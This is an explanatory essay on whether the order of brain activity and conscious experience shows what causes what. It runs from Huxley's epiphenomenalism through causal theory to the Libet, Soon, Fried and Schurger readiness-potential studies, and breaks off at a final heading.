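# Whether the Order of Conscious Experience and Brain Activity Can Show What Causes What

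## What does it mean for an experience to be a cause?

An experience has causal efficacy if it helps to bring something about. Most people believe that experiences do this. Someone who snatches a hand from a hot pan will say that the pain made them do it, and someone who stands up will say that they decided to. Since the 1980s, some scientists have challenged this view with laboratory work on timing. Brain activity connected with a movement or a perception often begins before the person reports any experience of it, and these scientists conclude that the experience comes too late to cause anything. Their critics answer that an experience can have earlier causes in the brain and still have effects of its own.

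### Epiphenomenalism

Epiphenomenalists hold that brain events cause mental events, such as pains and decisions, but that mental events have no physical effects. This view is much older than the experiments. In 1755, the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet described a version in which the soul is a spectator of a body that reasons and carries out plans by itself. The English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley made the view famous. *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (Huxley, 1874) compares the consciousness of animals to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine sounds but which does nothing to drive the engine. Huxley then extended the comparison to humans, claiming that the feeling of willing an act is only a symbol of the brain state that causes the act.

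Huxley argued separately that the brain causes experience and that experience causes nothing. For the first claim, he relied on order. Anyone who sticks a pin into himself, he said, can confirm that a change in the nerves immediately precedes the pain, and we have no better reason for calling any event the cause of another. For the second claim, he pointed to a frog that had lost part of its brain, and with it (he assumed) all consciousness, but still hopped and swam as well as before. He also described a French soldier with a head wound who, during regular spells, could write a letter or roll and smoke a cigarette but did not respond to pins or electric shocks. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the soldier was unconscious. Even if he was, the case shows only that some complicated behavior can occur without consciousness, and consciousness might still affect behavior when it is present.

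The American psychologist William James rejected the theory that feelings have no effects. In a famous comparison in *Are We Automata?* (1879), he wrote that if the theory were true, feeling could no more act on the nerves than a shadow can act on the steps of the traveller it accompanies. He objected that the argument from frogs works equally well in reverse, since one could start from the human brain, whose intelligent work goes along with consciousness, and infer that a frog's spinal cord must be a little conscious too. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he offered circumstantial evidence that consciousness does have effects. It is intense when a person hesitates, as before a dangerous leap, and minimal in habitual action, as one would expect if it helps to steer behaviour. Pleasure also tends to accompany what is good for an animal, and pain what harms it. James argued that natural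 selection could not have produced this match if feelings had no effects.

*Epiphenomenalism* (Robinson, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1999) gives the epiphenomenalist's answer to that last point: selection can act on the brain events that cause the feelings, and if those events match, the feelings will too. Robinson also notes that physicians used "epiphenomenon" for a symptom that accompanies a disease without contributing to its course. He found no use of "epiphenomenalism" for the theory earlier than the one in James's *Principles*.

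Modern epiphenomenalists usually argue from causal closure rather than from timing. Causal closure is the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause. If experiences are not physical, as dualists hold, then nerves and muscles account for every movement and the experience contributes nothing. Kozuch (2020), in *Consciousness and Action*, suggests that philosophers have adopted epiphenomenalism "under duress", because they wanted to keep experience non-physical without giving up a scientific account of the body. Materialists, who take experiences to be physical, escape this form of the argument, but many of them still face the related exclusion argument, which does not depend on timing either.

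### Three arrangements of causes

Suppose activity in someone's brain begins about half a second before their hand moves, and they report that the urge to move came about a fifth of a second before the movement. Benjamin Libet and his colleagues found roughly this in the early 1980s. At least three arrangements of causes would produce that order.

| Arrangement | Causal path | Does the experience help to cause the action? |
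|---|---|---|
| Chain | brain event → experience → action | Yes |
| Common cause | experience ← brain event → action | No |
| Identity | earlier brain event → later brain event, which is the experience → action | Yes |

In a chain, the brain activity comes first because it causes the urge, which then causes the movement. With a common cause, one brain event causes the urge and the movement separately. The experience is then a by-product, an effect that does not help cause the outcome. Similarly, falling air pressure makes a barometer's needle drop and also brings a storm. The needle moves before the storm and is a reliable sign of it, but does not cause it. Epiphenomenalists think that pains and decisions are related to behavior as the needle is to the storm.

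On the identity view, an experience is one of the brain events, much as a flash of lightning is an electrical discharge. Earlier brain activity leads up to that event, and the experience causes whatever the event causes. Someone who holds this view would therefore expect brain activity to precede awareness. Nahmias (2002), in *When consciousness matters*, observes that nobody who rejects dualism should be surprised by this order.

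Even if an experience is a brain event that moves the hand, the fact that it feels like something might contribute nothing to the movement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* illustrates this with a soprano who shatters a window by singing the word "freedom" on a high note. The sound has both a pitch and a meaning, but only its pitch explains why the window breaks. Philosophers call this view property epiphenomenalism, to distinguish it from Huxley's claim that mental events cause nothing at all. Timing the brain event more accurately would not help decide whether property epiphenomenalism is true.

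Order can rule out a cause in some cases. People who touch a hot stove sometimes pull the hand away before they feel any pain. On the usual assumption that causes do not come after their effects, the pain did not cause that withdrawal. The half-second example is a much weaker finding, because there the experience came after an earlier brain event but still before the action. Robinson accepts that the stove cases cannot show that pain never makes anyone pull away. An epiphenomenalist could suppose that milder burns follow the same pattern unnoticed, but the stove cases give no independent reason to think so.

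### Total and local epiphenomenalism

The word "epiphenomenalism" is often used for two different claims. Total epiphenomenalism, the doctrine described so far, holds that experiences have no physical effects. Local epiphenomenalism holds only that a particular experience, or kind of experience, does not cause a certain kind of action. Kozuch uses this distinction to separate the classical doctrine from its contemporary, laboratory-based successors. A classical epiphenomenalist denies that the pain of stepping on a thorn causes a shriek. Someone persuaded by Libet's results may accept that it does and deny only that the felt urge to flex a wrist causes the flexing.

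The psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of conscious will is an example of a local claim. Nahmias, who reviewed it, calls it "modular epiphenomenalism". On this view, one brain system produces the action, while another interprets the action and produces the feeling of having willed it, too late to influence the behavior. Wegner held that the feeling still helps people remember what they have done and feel responsible for it. The same experience could therefore play no part in causing a movement and still be a cause of a later memory.

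Much of Wegner's evidence comes from cases where the feeling of willing and the action occur separately, such as when people push the pointer of a Ouija board without feeling that they are doing so. Nahmias replies that these exceptions do not show that the feeling has no effect in ordinary cases, where it and the action occur together. A cause can contribute to an action when it is present, even if the action sometimes happens without it.

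One reason to draw only local conclusions from timing experiments is that they rely on participants' reports of when the urge came, and making a report is a physical act. If total epiphenomenalism is true, the urge did not help cause the report used to date it. Robinson notes that the experiments neither show nor are meant to show that experiences do not contribute to reports of them. A total epiphenomenalist can still trust the report by holding that one brain event caused both the urge and, a little later, the words, so the words would not have come without the urge. This reply defends the doctrine against the charge that it makes self-knowledge impossible, but it is not evidence that the doctrine is true.

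### Phenomenal and access consciousness

The word "experience" needs as careful a definition as "epiphenomenalism". Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, argued that researchers use "consciousness" for at least two different things. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when tasting salt or having a headache. In the definition that Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* takes up from Block, a state is access conscious if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech.

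Experience and access, the ability to reason about something or mention it, usually occur together, but one may occur without the other. Mathieson (2024), in *Consciousness, Causation, and Confusion*, adapts an example of Block's in which a man absorbed in writing suddenly notices that a leaf blower has been droning outside his window for some time. The drone was plausibly part of his experience all along, if only faintly, although he could not have reasoned about it or mentioned it until that moment. Chalmers (1997), in *Availability*, argues that one can imagine either without the other, so the concepts differ even if the two always occur together.

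Confusing phenomenal consciousness with access consciousness leads to bad causal inferences, and Block's main illustration was blindsight. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, but some can guess correctly whether a line shown there is vertical or horizontal. Because they do not use this information spontaneously, several writers concluded that consciousness must have the function of making information available for reasoning and action. Block objected that both kinds of consciousness are missing in the blind field. Clearly, the patients lack access and access has to do with guiding action, but these writers attributed that function to the felt quality of seeing without separate evidence.

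Epiphenomenalism is therefore hardest to dismiss when it concerns phenomenal consciousness. An access-conscious state is by definition available for controlling action, so it can affect action, though on a given occasion it may go unused. Mathieson thinks the separation between access and feeling can go too far. Defining access only by what it does, and feeling only by how it feels, makes it look as if feeling could be removed without changing behavior. The way pain feels may well be part of what makes people avoid it, and Mathieson sees nothing in Block's distinction that rules this out.

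### Difference-making and production

Mathieson also complains that writers on both sides of the dispute seldom explain what they mean by "cause". In *Two Concepts of Causation*, the philosopher Ned Hall argues that the word covers two relations, which he calls dependence and production. Dependence, which many others call difference-making, holds when one event would not have happened without another. Production holds when one event helps to bring about another through a continuous series of steps.

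An event can depend on another event that did not help produce it. In an example Hall discusses, heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it on fire in June. Without the rain there would have been no forest left to burn, so the June fire depends on the rain, but the rain did not help produce it. An event can also be produced by something it does not depend on, as Caesar's death may have been. More than one of the stab wounds was probably enough to kill him, in which case his death did not depend on any single wound, though each may have helped produce it.

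When someone burns a hand, feels pain and pulls the hand away, the difference-making question is whether the hand would have stayed where it was without the pain. Mathieson, following the philosophers Christian List and Peter Menzies, states the idea as two conditionals: if the cause were to occur, the effect would occur, and if the cause were not to occur, the effect would not. A looser version requires only that the cause make the effect more likely. The production question is whether the pain was one of the steps by which the burn led to the movement.

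The difference-making test can mistake two effects of a common cause for cause and effect. If a single brain event causes both an urge and a movement, it can sound true that without the urge there would have been no movement, because a missing urge suggests that the brain event was missing too. The same reasoning would make a falling barometer a cause of the storm that follows. Philosophers avoid this mistake by imagining the urge gone but the earlier brain event still in place. Hall points out that adding a rule that causes must come before their effects would not be enough, since one effect of a common cause can occur before another.

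Philosophers have not settled how making a difference to an effect relates to producing it. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, proposes that these are two ways of talking about a single underlying causal structure, and Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, surveys the main theories of causation and finds that none gives a complete analysis. Robinson notes that an epiphenomenalist could concede that experiences make a difference to behavior in some sense, and still claim to be right if brain activity alone produces the behavior. Two people might therefore accept the same measurements of when an urge occurred, and even agree on what would have happened without it, but disagree about whether it was a cause.

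## How does the argument from temporal order run?

The argument from temporal order is the inference that an experience does not cause an action because relevant brain activity came before the experience. Scientists usually state it in a sentence or two while commenting on Libet's experiments. In *Conscious intention and motor cognition*, the neuroscientist Haggard (2005) noted that conscious intention follows the start of preparatory brain activity, and concluded that conscious intention does not cause our actions, since "a cause cannot occur after its effect". In *Free Will and the Control of Action*, the psychologists Roediger, Goode and Zaromb (2008) thought it clear that an intention cannot cause an action if it comes later than "a neural event that precedes and correlates with the action". Mathieson quotes both passages as examples of confused reasoning about causes.

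Libet and colleagues (1983), in *Time of conscious intention to act*, concluded that the brain can begin to initiate a voluntary act unconsciously, and that this limits how far people can consciously initiate and control such acts. They did not conclude that conscious intentions have no effects.

Written out in full, the argument of Haggard and of Roediger and colleagues has three premises and a conclusion:

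1. Preparatory brain activity begins before the person is aware of intending to move.
2. That brain activity initiates the movement.
3. A cause cannot occur after its effect.
4. Therefore, the conscious intention does not cause the movement.

Much of the debate has been about the facts. According to Kozuch, one can resist the conclusion by disputing either when the brain initiates the movement or when the person becomes aware of willing it. He accepts that if both times are right, the willing did not cause the movement. However, the conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. The intention did not start the brain activity, because it came later. But it came before the movement, and the third premise does not exclude it as one of the movement's causes.

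### When the experience comes after the action

The third premise does rule out an experience as a cause of an action when the experience follows the action itself. In the hot-stove cases, the hand moves before the pain arrives, so the pain did not start the withdrawal. This conclusion doesn't depend on knowing which nerves moved the hand. It requires only the order of the two events and the principle that causes do not come after their effects, which few people doubt in everyday cases.

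Even here, the argument rules out pain only as a cause of what had already happened. Mathieson points out that actions are processes with parts. Pulling a hand away takes time, so a pain that arrives halfway through comes too late to start the movement but early enough to speed up the rest. The stove cases do show, as Robinson says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that pain is not necessary for a withdrawal.

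Libet's participants, by contrast, reported the urge before the movement, and Haggard does not claim that it came afterwards. He might make his principle fit by counting the preparatory brain activity as the first part of the action, so that the intention arrives after the action has begun. Like the pain that arrives halfway through the withdrawal, the intention would then not have caused the beginning of the action, but it might have helped to cause the rest, including the muscle contraction.

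### When the experience comes between brain activity and movement

Anyone who applies the argument to Libet's results must therefore rely on the second premise. They reason that the brain activity initiated the movement, so the intention did not cause it.

Suppose someone sets up a row of ten dominoes and pushes the first one. Its fall initiates everything that follows, and it precedes and correlates with the fall of the tenth, as Roediger and colleagues require. But the first domino makes the tenth fall by way of the fifth. The fifth is also a cause, because the last five would have stayed standing if someone had held it upright.

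The philosopher Alfred Mele makes the same point with a firecracker in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* (Mele, 2018). He imagines someone claiming that a burning fuse cannot cause an explosion because lighting the fuse caused the burning. But the lighting and the burning are both causes, since the firecracker would not have exploded if the fuse had gone out early.

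A defender of the argument has to add a premise to conclude that the intention was not a cause. One possible premise is that a real cause has no causes of its own, but by that standard almost nothing would be a cause. The first domino falls because a finger pushes it, and the brain activity in Libet's experiments had earlier causes too, such as the experimenter's instructions. Mathieson replies that no theory of causation imposes this requirement: "Causes have causes, and consciousness is no exception."

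The requirement may seem plausible because it matches a popular picture of free will. Haggard attributes to Descartes the idea that the mind selects an action and then makes the body perform it by way of the brain. If a free choice has to start this process with no relevant brain activity before it, then earlier brain activity is a serious problem. Balaguer (2019), in *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism*, separates a backward-looking worry about what causes our decisions from a forward-looking worry that our decisions do not cause our actions. Early brain activity bears directly on the backward-looking worry, but the argument from temporal order uses it to draw a conclusion about the forward-looking one.

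Alternatively, the defender can add that the brain activity produces the movement by a route that bypasses the intention. Wegner's theory includes such a bypass, with separate brain systems for acting and for the feeling of having willed the act. In the domino example, the first domino would start two rows, a short one that rings a bell and a long one that ends with the tenth domino. The bell would ring before the tenth domino fell, but the tenth domino would still fall if the bell were silenced.

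If the brain works like this, the intention is a by-product. The times alone do not show that it does, since a bell in the middle of a single row could ring at the same moment. Wegner himself wrote in *Mind's Best Trick* (2003) that the readiness potential, the slow electrical change that Libet recorded before movements, shows by itself only that some kind of brain activity reliably comes before voluntary action.

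### Does coming first make the brain activity the cause?

Scientists also use order as positive evidence that brain activity causes the experience, as Huxley did when he asked people to prick themselves with a pin. This evidence is weaker than it may seem. In *Conscious Intention and Brain Activity*, an exchange of views between Haggard and Libet (2001), Haggard called precedence necessary but not sufficient for causation. Mathieson repeats an example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, in which factory hooters in Manchester sound at five o'clock and workers in London then leave their jobs, although the hooters do not cause them to leave.

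Haggard and his colleague Eimer tested whether the readiness potential, which comes before the intention, could be its cause. They compared trials on which people reported an early intention with trials on which they reported a late one. If the readiness potential caused the intention, it should have started earlier on the early-intention trials, but it started later. A related signal, the lateralized readiness potential, did start earlier on those trials. It appears when activity grows stronger on the side of the brain opposite the hand that is about to move, which means that the brain has by then selected a hand. Haggard and Eimer concluded that the lateralized signal could be the cause of the intention but that the readiness potential could not.

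Haggard's only ground for thinking that the lateralized signal caused the intention, and not the other way around, was that the signal came first. The researchers had found the correlation between the two by other means. The order gave that correlation a direction, but it did not rule out a still earlier event that caused both.

Epiphenomenalists face a difficulty if they rely on order in this way. They say that people who infer that volitions cause movements because volitions regularly come before them commit the fallacy of *post hoc, ergo propter hoc*, or treating whatever follows an event as its effect. The same warning applies to inferring that brain activity causes volitions because it regularly comes before them. If coming first is evidence of causation, it is also evidence that volitions cause movements.

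An epiphenomenalist could answer that the two cases differ because the brain activity offers a rival explanation of the movement. *The biological function of consciousness* cites Wegner and Wheatley's finding that people may see a thought as the cause of an act when the thought comes before the act, is consistent with it and has no likely competitor. Someone who learns of a competitor should become less confident that the thought was responsible. But early brain activity competes with the urge only if it moves the hand without the urge. If it produces the urge, which then moves the hand, both are causes, like the first and fifth dominoes in a falling row.

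### What if the experience had come first?

Many discussions of the experiments compare two possible orders of events, and Batthyany summarizes the reasoning in *Mental Causation After Libet and Soon*. If conscious intentions cause movements, as most people believe, the intention should come before the events in the brain and muscles that produce the movement. If brain activity causes both the intention and the movement, the brain activity should come first. Haggard wrote that if the intention had come before the readiness potential, it could have initiated the brain's preparation, and conscious free will would have been "tenable".

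"Tenable" is the right word, because that result would not have shown that a mind had acted on a brain. Scalp electrodes pick up only part of the brain's activity, and an earlier event that they missed might have caused both the intention and the readiness potential. A materialist would have interpreted the result as one brain event causing another.

Batthyany argues that many theories predict the order that Libet found, including some on which conscious choices are real causes that cannot be reduced to physical events. The result counts against the narrower claim that the conscious intention set off the preparatory activity.

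Even this narrower conclusion depends on accurate timing. Haggard noted that his work with Eimer had shrunk the gap between the relevant brain signal and the reported intention. If people reported their intentions about half a second late, the actual intention would come before the signal, and a believer in conscious free will could suggest that the intention caused the brain to select the movement. Haggard doubted that the known biases in judging the time of events could produce so large an error by themselves, and he added that the other arguments against this view would remain.

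### Brain activity that already fixes the outcome

Defenders of the argument can improve it by saying more about the early brain activity than that it came first. They can claim that it had already settled what would happen:

1. Before the person has the experience, brain activity has fixed whether, when and how the movement will occur.
2. That activity would have led to the same movement without the experience.
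3. If the movement would have been the same without the experience, the experience did not help to cause it.
4. Therefore, the experience did not help to cause the movement.

This conclusion follows from its premises, none of which requires causes to be uncaused. The evidence for those premises has to include much more than a difference in time.

To support the first premise, researchers would have to predict individual movements, with very few errors, from brain activity recorded before the experience. In the best-known attempt, Soon and colleagues (2008) used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, several seconds before the person reported deciding. They were right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The philosopher Fischborn notes that they nevertheless concluded that unconscious brain activity determines conscious decisions.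 One would expect the same success rate if the activity reflected a mild early leaning toward one button, which the person could still abandon. Batthyany thinks that detailed studies of single participants might do better.

The readiness potential is harder to use for this purpose. According to *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, it is barely visible on a single trial, so researchers extract it by averaging recordings from many movements. Kozuch points out that these averages include only trials on which the person moved, so they would not reveal whether similar activity often arises and fades without any movement. To find out, researchers would have to look for the activity first and then count how often a movement followed.

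Anyone arguing from temporal order would also have to show that nothing later could have changed the outcome. Roediger and colleagues describe experiments in which people respond to a letter on a screen but must not respond if they hear a tone. Whichever process finishes first, responding or stopping, determines what the person does, even if the other started earlier. People have stopped after a readiness potential had begun, so an early start does not fix the outcome.

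Even perfect prediction of our actions would not show that our decisions have no effect on them. Anyone who sees the first domino fall can predict that the tenth will fall, but the tenth still depends on the fifth. Robinson suggests that if our actions were predictable while we thought we were still weighing our options, we would be under some illusion about how much our decisions affect what we do. We might well be wrong about how open the options were, but the decision could still be one of the steps that led to the action.

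The second premise therefore needs its own evidence. Ideally, researchers would remove the experience, leave the early brain activity in place and see whether the movement changed. Experiments with hypnosis come close. In *Chasing the Rainbow*, Oakley and Halligan (2017) cite work in which people made self-initiated movements after a hypnotic suggestion, without experiencing an intention to move. A readiness potential also came before these movements. Oakley and Halligan suggest, as one possible conclusion, that the experience is not part of the processing that leads to a movement. The experiments are good evidence that this kind of brain activity can lead to movement without the experience. They are weaker evidence about ordinary movements, because hypnosis may change more than the experience, and the brain may have more than one way to produce the same movement.

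The third premise is false as it stands because a cause can produce something that would have happened anyway, as with Caesar's wounds. In Mele's example, Billy's sister drives him to work, but his brother would otherwise have got him there at the same time. An intention could likewise cause a movement that some other process would have produced without it. To avoid this objection, defenders of the argument have to claim that the early activity did move the hand without the experience's help, not just that it could have. They would have to trace the path from that activity to the muscles and find that neither the experience nor its neural basis, the brain event it depends on, is part of it.

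## What did the experiments on brain activity before decisions find?

Neuroscientists have known since the 1960s that an electrical signal called the readiness potential builds up over the scalp for a second or more before people move at a time of their own choosing. Libet et al. wanted to know whether the conscious wish to move arises equally early. They had to time that wish, which only the person moving could observe, to within a fraction of a second and compare it with a brain recording of the same movements.

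### Libet's clock

They recruited six right-handed college students, but one produced a signal too weak to be of much use, so the results come mainly from five. Each student attended at least six half-day sessions. They sat in a reclining chair and looked at the center of a small round screen two meters away. A spot of light moved around the edge of the screen like the second hand of a clock, but completed each turn in 2.56 seconds. After one full turn, the students could flick the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. To encourage spontaneous movements, the experimenters told them to let the urge "appear on its own at any time". Electrodes on the forearm detected the first muscle activity, which served as time zero.

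A few seconds after moving, each student reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Researchers call this time W. In some sessions the students read the position off a numbered dial, and in others they said only whether the spot's final resting place came before or after the position they remembered. Both methods gave similar results, with W falling on average about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active.

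People make errors when they match an event to a moving spot, so the team tried to measure the error. In separate series of trials, they delivered a faint pulse to the back of the hand at random moments, and the students reported where the spot was when they felt it. On average, the students placed the pulse about 50 milliseconds before it occurred. If they also placed their urges about 50 milliseconds too early, the urges came about 150 milliseconds before the movement. Nobody can check that assumption directly, because an experimenter cannot deliver an urge at a known moment.

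To time the brain activity, the team recorded the voltage on the scalp. They lined up the recordings of 40 movements by the moment of muscle activity and averaged them, so that voltage changes unrelated to the movement tended to cancel out. One investigator then judged by eye where the main negative shift began, and another checked the judgment. As a second measure, they calculated the point after which 90 percent of the area under the curve lay.

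The onset depended on the kind of series. In some series, the students recalled planning a few of the 40 movements a little in advance. In the others, they described every movement as spontaneous, and in a handful of those series the main shift began unusually late.

| Series of 40 movements | Number of series | Start of main shift (ms before movement) | W (ms before movement) | Average gap (ms) |
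|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some movements planned in advance | 12 | 1,025 | 233 | about 800 |
| All spontaneous | 20 | 535 | 192 | 343 |
| All spontaneous, late shift | 5 | 270 | 183 | 87 |

The well-known figure of about 350 milliseconds comes from the 20 series in the middle row. Correcting W for the error measured with skin pulses usually made the gap larger, because it moved the estimated time of the urge closer to the movement. The smallest gap, 87 milliseconds, depends on judging the onset by eye, and it grows to 334 milliseconds with the area measure.

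The figure of 350 milliseconds is the difference between two averages. The team could not see the readiness potential on single trials, so they could not say how long before any particular urge the activity had begun. They did check whether a few unusual trials might have produced the result. The averaged signal started before the average W in all 37 series, and in 26 of the 36 series they examined, none of the 40 individual W reports came before the signal's average onset. This makes it hard to attribute the order to averaging, at least if the students' reports were roughly accurate.

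From this early activity, the team concluded that the brain "decides" to initiate the act, "or, at the least, prepare to initiate" it, before the person is aware of a decision. Preparing differs from deciding, because people can prepare for something and then not do it. The students reported some urges that they did not act on. In those cases they waited for another urge, and the team recorded only the brain activity before the eventual movement, so the averages did not include the abandoned urges.

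### Predicting a choice from a brain scan

Libet's students chose when to move but not which movement to make, so the readiness potential might reflect only general preparation. The gap was also short enough for critics to blame it on inaccurate reports. In 2008, Soon, Brass and colleagues tried to avoid both problems in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* by giving people a choice of two buttons and examining brain activity from much earlier.

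The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. In the scanner, participants watched letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they chose the left or right button and pressed it immediately. They then identified the letter that was on the screen when they made the choice. On average they pressed after about 22 seconds, and almost nine times out of ten they placed their decision within the last second before the press.

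The study had a small final sample of 12 people. The team screened 36 people and scanned 14 who had pressed both buttons about equally often without being told to. They then dropped one for favoring the right button and another whose reports suggested that many of her presses were not spontaneous.

The overall level of activity in the relevant regions was the same before left and right presses, so the researchers looked for information in the fine pattern of activity. For each small sphere of brain tissue, they trained a computer program on nine of a participant's ten scanning runs to tell patterns that preceded left presses from those that preceded right presses, then tested it on the tenth. They repeated this until every run had served as the test, and did the same for 13 points in time around the decision.

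Two regions, the frontopolar cortex at the front of the brain and part of the parietal cortex toward the back, contained information about the coming choice before the time at which participants reported making it. The frontopolar signal was present seven seconds before the decision. Allowing for the delay in the blood response, Soon and colleagues put the underlying neural activity at up to ten seconds before. Errors in reporting the letter could not plausibly account for a gap that long.

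The accuracy, about 60 percent, was much less impressive than the lead time. Soon and colleagues plotted this figure for the places in the brain where prediction had worked, so it probably overstates the method's accuracy a little. The researchers combined all of a run's left presses into one pattern and all its right presses into another, and the program labeled these patterns rather than individual presses. With ten runs, each participant supplied 20 patterns, so 60 percent accuracy means about 12 correct labels instead of the 10 expected by chance. Predictions of single presses from single stretches of brain activity would presumably be less accurate.

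The team gave several reasons to think the program had not picked up something left over from the previous trial. The early information appeared about 12 seconds after that trial had ended, and it grew stronger with time instead of fading. The participants' runs of same-side presses also looked like those of a random sequence, and head movements carried no information about the choice.

In a separate analysis, the researchers tried to predict when people would press a button rather than which one they would press. They found information about timing up to five seconds ahead, mostly in the supplementary motor area and the region just in front of it, which help to organize movements. The program was right 56.7 percent of the time when distinguishing activity six seconds before the decision from activity ten seconds before, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

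They also scanned seven people who chose a hand on cue, held the choice in mind for several seconds and then acted on it. The frontopolar cortex carried information about the choice while these people were consciously making it. Soon and colleagues suggested that this region may be where the brain first makes the decision, and that the parietal region stores it until it reaches awareness. Their evidence is equally consistent with a mild early leaning toward one button. John-Dylan Haynes, who led the work, said in a press release on the German science news service idw that it was still necessary to investigate whether a decision prepared in this way "can still be reversed".

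### Recordings from single neurons

Brain scans are slow, and scalp electrodes blur together the activity of millions of cells. In *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) avoided both problems by recording from 1,019 individual neurons in twelve patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had placed electrodes inside their brains. The patients moved a finger whenever they wanted and reported when they had first felt the urge.

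Over roughly the 1.5 seconds before the reported urge, more and more neurons changed their firing rate. Fried and colleagues found that 128 of 760 neurons in the medial frontal cortex, the inner surface of the front of the brain, departed from their baseline firing rate, 55 by firing faster and 73 by firing more slowly. The proportion was highest in the supplementary motor area proper, at 37 out of 163. When patients could choose which hand to use, neurons on the side of the brain opposite the chosen hand increased their firing more than neurons on the same side, according to the review *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions*.

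Fried and colleagues used the activity of 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area to predict a patient's decision to move on single trials, with more than 80 percent accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the patient reported it. Of the three studies, this one gives the strongest evidence that early activity carries information about what a person is about to do. It shows that medial frontal neurons behave differently shortly before a reported urge than they did earlier. However, the analysis started from urges that had occurred, so, like Libet's averages, it could not show how often the same pattern appeared and then faded without an urge or movement following.

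Fried and colleagues explained their results with a model in which the decision emerges when the change in neurons' firing crosses a threshold. Libet's team had treated the start of the build-up as the decisive event. If the decisive event is instead the threshold crossing, the early activity may need a quite different interpretation.

### How random fluctuations produce a ramp

In 2012, Aaron Schurger and his colleagues proposed that when people have no particular reason to move at one moment rather than another, random fluctuations in brain activity help determine when they move. In their model, the fluctuations add up over time, and the person moves when the total reaches a threshold. Researchers call this a stochastic accumulator, where "stochastic" means that chance plays a part.

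Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, use the same model with its original settings. In each small step of time Δt, the level of activity x changes as follows:

change in x = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a constant input that pushes the level up, and may correspond to the person's standing intention to move at some point. The term kx is a leak, which drains activity faster as the level rises. The last term is noise, where ξ is a random number drawn afresh at every step, equally likely to be positive or negative and usually between −1 and 1, and c sets the size of the noise. The settings are I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and c = 0.1, with a threshold of 0.298.

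Without random noise, the level would climb until the input and the leak balanced, at 0.11 ÷ 0.5 = 0.22. It would stay there, below the threshold, so the simulated person would never move.

One trial can be worked through by hand in half-second steps, instead of the thousandth of a second that a computer would use. The level starts at zero. Suppose the first random number is 0.6. The input adds 0.11 × 0.5 = 0.055, there is nothing yet to leak away, and the noise adds 0.1 × 0.6 × √0.5, or about 0.042. The level after half a second is therefore about 0.10. The rest of the trial follows in the same way, using random numbers made up for this illustration.

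| Time (s) | Random number | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | −0.4 | 0.17 |
| 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| 2.5 | −1.3 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | −0.5 | 0.14 |
| 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.32 |

At 4.5 seconds the level passes 0.298 and the simulated person moves. Nothing happened at three seconds except that the level was low, so the steady rise over the next second and a half doesn't show that the person unconsciously decided to move then. The level had been slightly higher at two seconds than it was at four, but that time it fell. If the last random number had been −1.3 instead of 1.2, the level would have dropped to 0.15 and the person would not have moved at 4.5 seconds.

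If a researcher lines up many such trials by the moment of crossing, much as Libet's team lined up trials by muscle activity, and averages them, the result is a smooth ramp that looks much like the readiness potential, although hardly any single trial looks like that. Every trial is at the threshold at time zero because the researcher set time zero at the crossing. The level changes gradually, so shortly before the crossing most trials are not far below the threshold. Further back, the trials have less and less in common, and their average approaches its ordinary level.

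The same thing happens with gamblers who bet a dollar at a time on fair coin tosses and stop when they are ten dollars ahead. If we average their winnings at each toss, counting back from the last, the average rises to ten dollars. It rises because we look only at tosses that led up to a win, not because the coins changed when the rise began.

On this account, the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect an unconscious decision. If any event in the model counts as the decision, it is the crossing of the threshold, which happens shortly before the movement and could be close to the time when people report the urge.

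Libet et al. (1983) had already considered a similar proposal, that the brain "decides" only when randomly varying activity reaches a threshold, perhaps at about the time of W. They replied that some bias in the random activity would still have to begin at the onset of the averaged signal, so the proposal merely divided the unconscious initiation into two stages. This reply fails because no new bias has to begin when the averaged ramp does. The accumulator's only bias is its constant input, which is present from the start of the trial.

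Schurger and colleagues also tested the model. They asked people to wait and move spontaneously, but sometimes interrupted them with a click that they had to respond to as fast as possible. If activity constantly rises and falls, some clicks will come when it is near the threshold, and responses to those clicks should be quick. The fastest responses did follow a slow negative drift in the scalp signal, although people could not have been preparing for a click they did not expect.

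Early activity still matters in the model. With these settings, a chance rise in the level shrinks by about 40 percent each second. Knowing the level one second before a movement would help predict what would happen, but later fluctuations would still have a large effect.

### Choices that matter and choices that do not

The exact moment when someone flicks a wrist has no consequences, so random fluctuations in brain activity could plausibly determine it. In 2019, Uri Maoz and his colleagues asked whether the same is true of choices that people care about. Their participants chose between nonprofit organizations. In some trials the choice affected which organization would get a donation, and in others it made no difference. The researchers found the usual readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but not before the ones that affected a donation.

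They also fitted models to the choices. According to the summary in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (Fong, Garrett and colleagues, 2026), an accumulator driven by noise captured the arbitrary decisions well but the deliberate ones less well. The deliberate decisions required a component that assesses the value of the options.

Some brain activity must have preceded the deliberate choices even without a readiness potential, because the brain had to compare the organizations. But the absence of a readiness potential makes it risky to generalize from Libet's experiment. If the signal is characteristic of choices that people have no reason to make one way or the other, we can learn little from its timing about how they decide whom to marry or whether to take a job.

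### Asking people before they move

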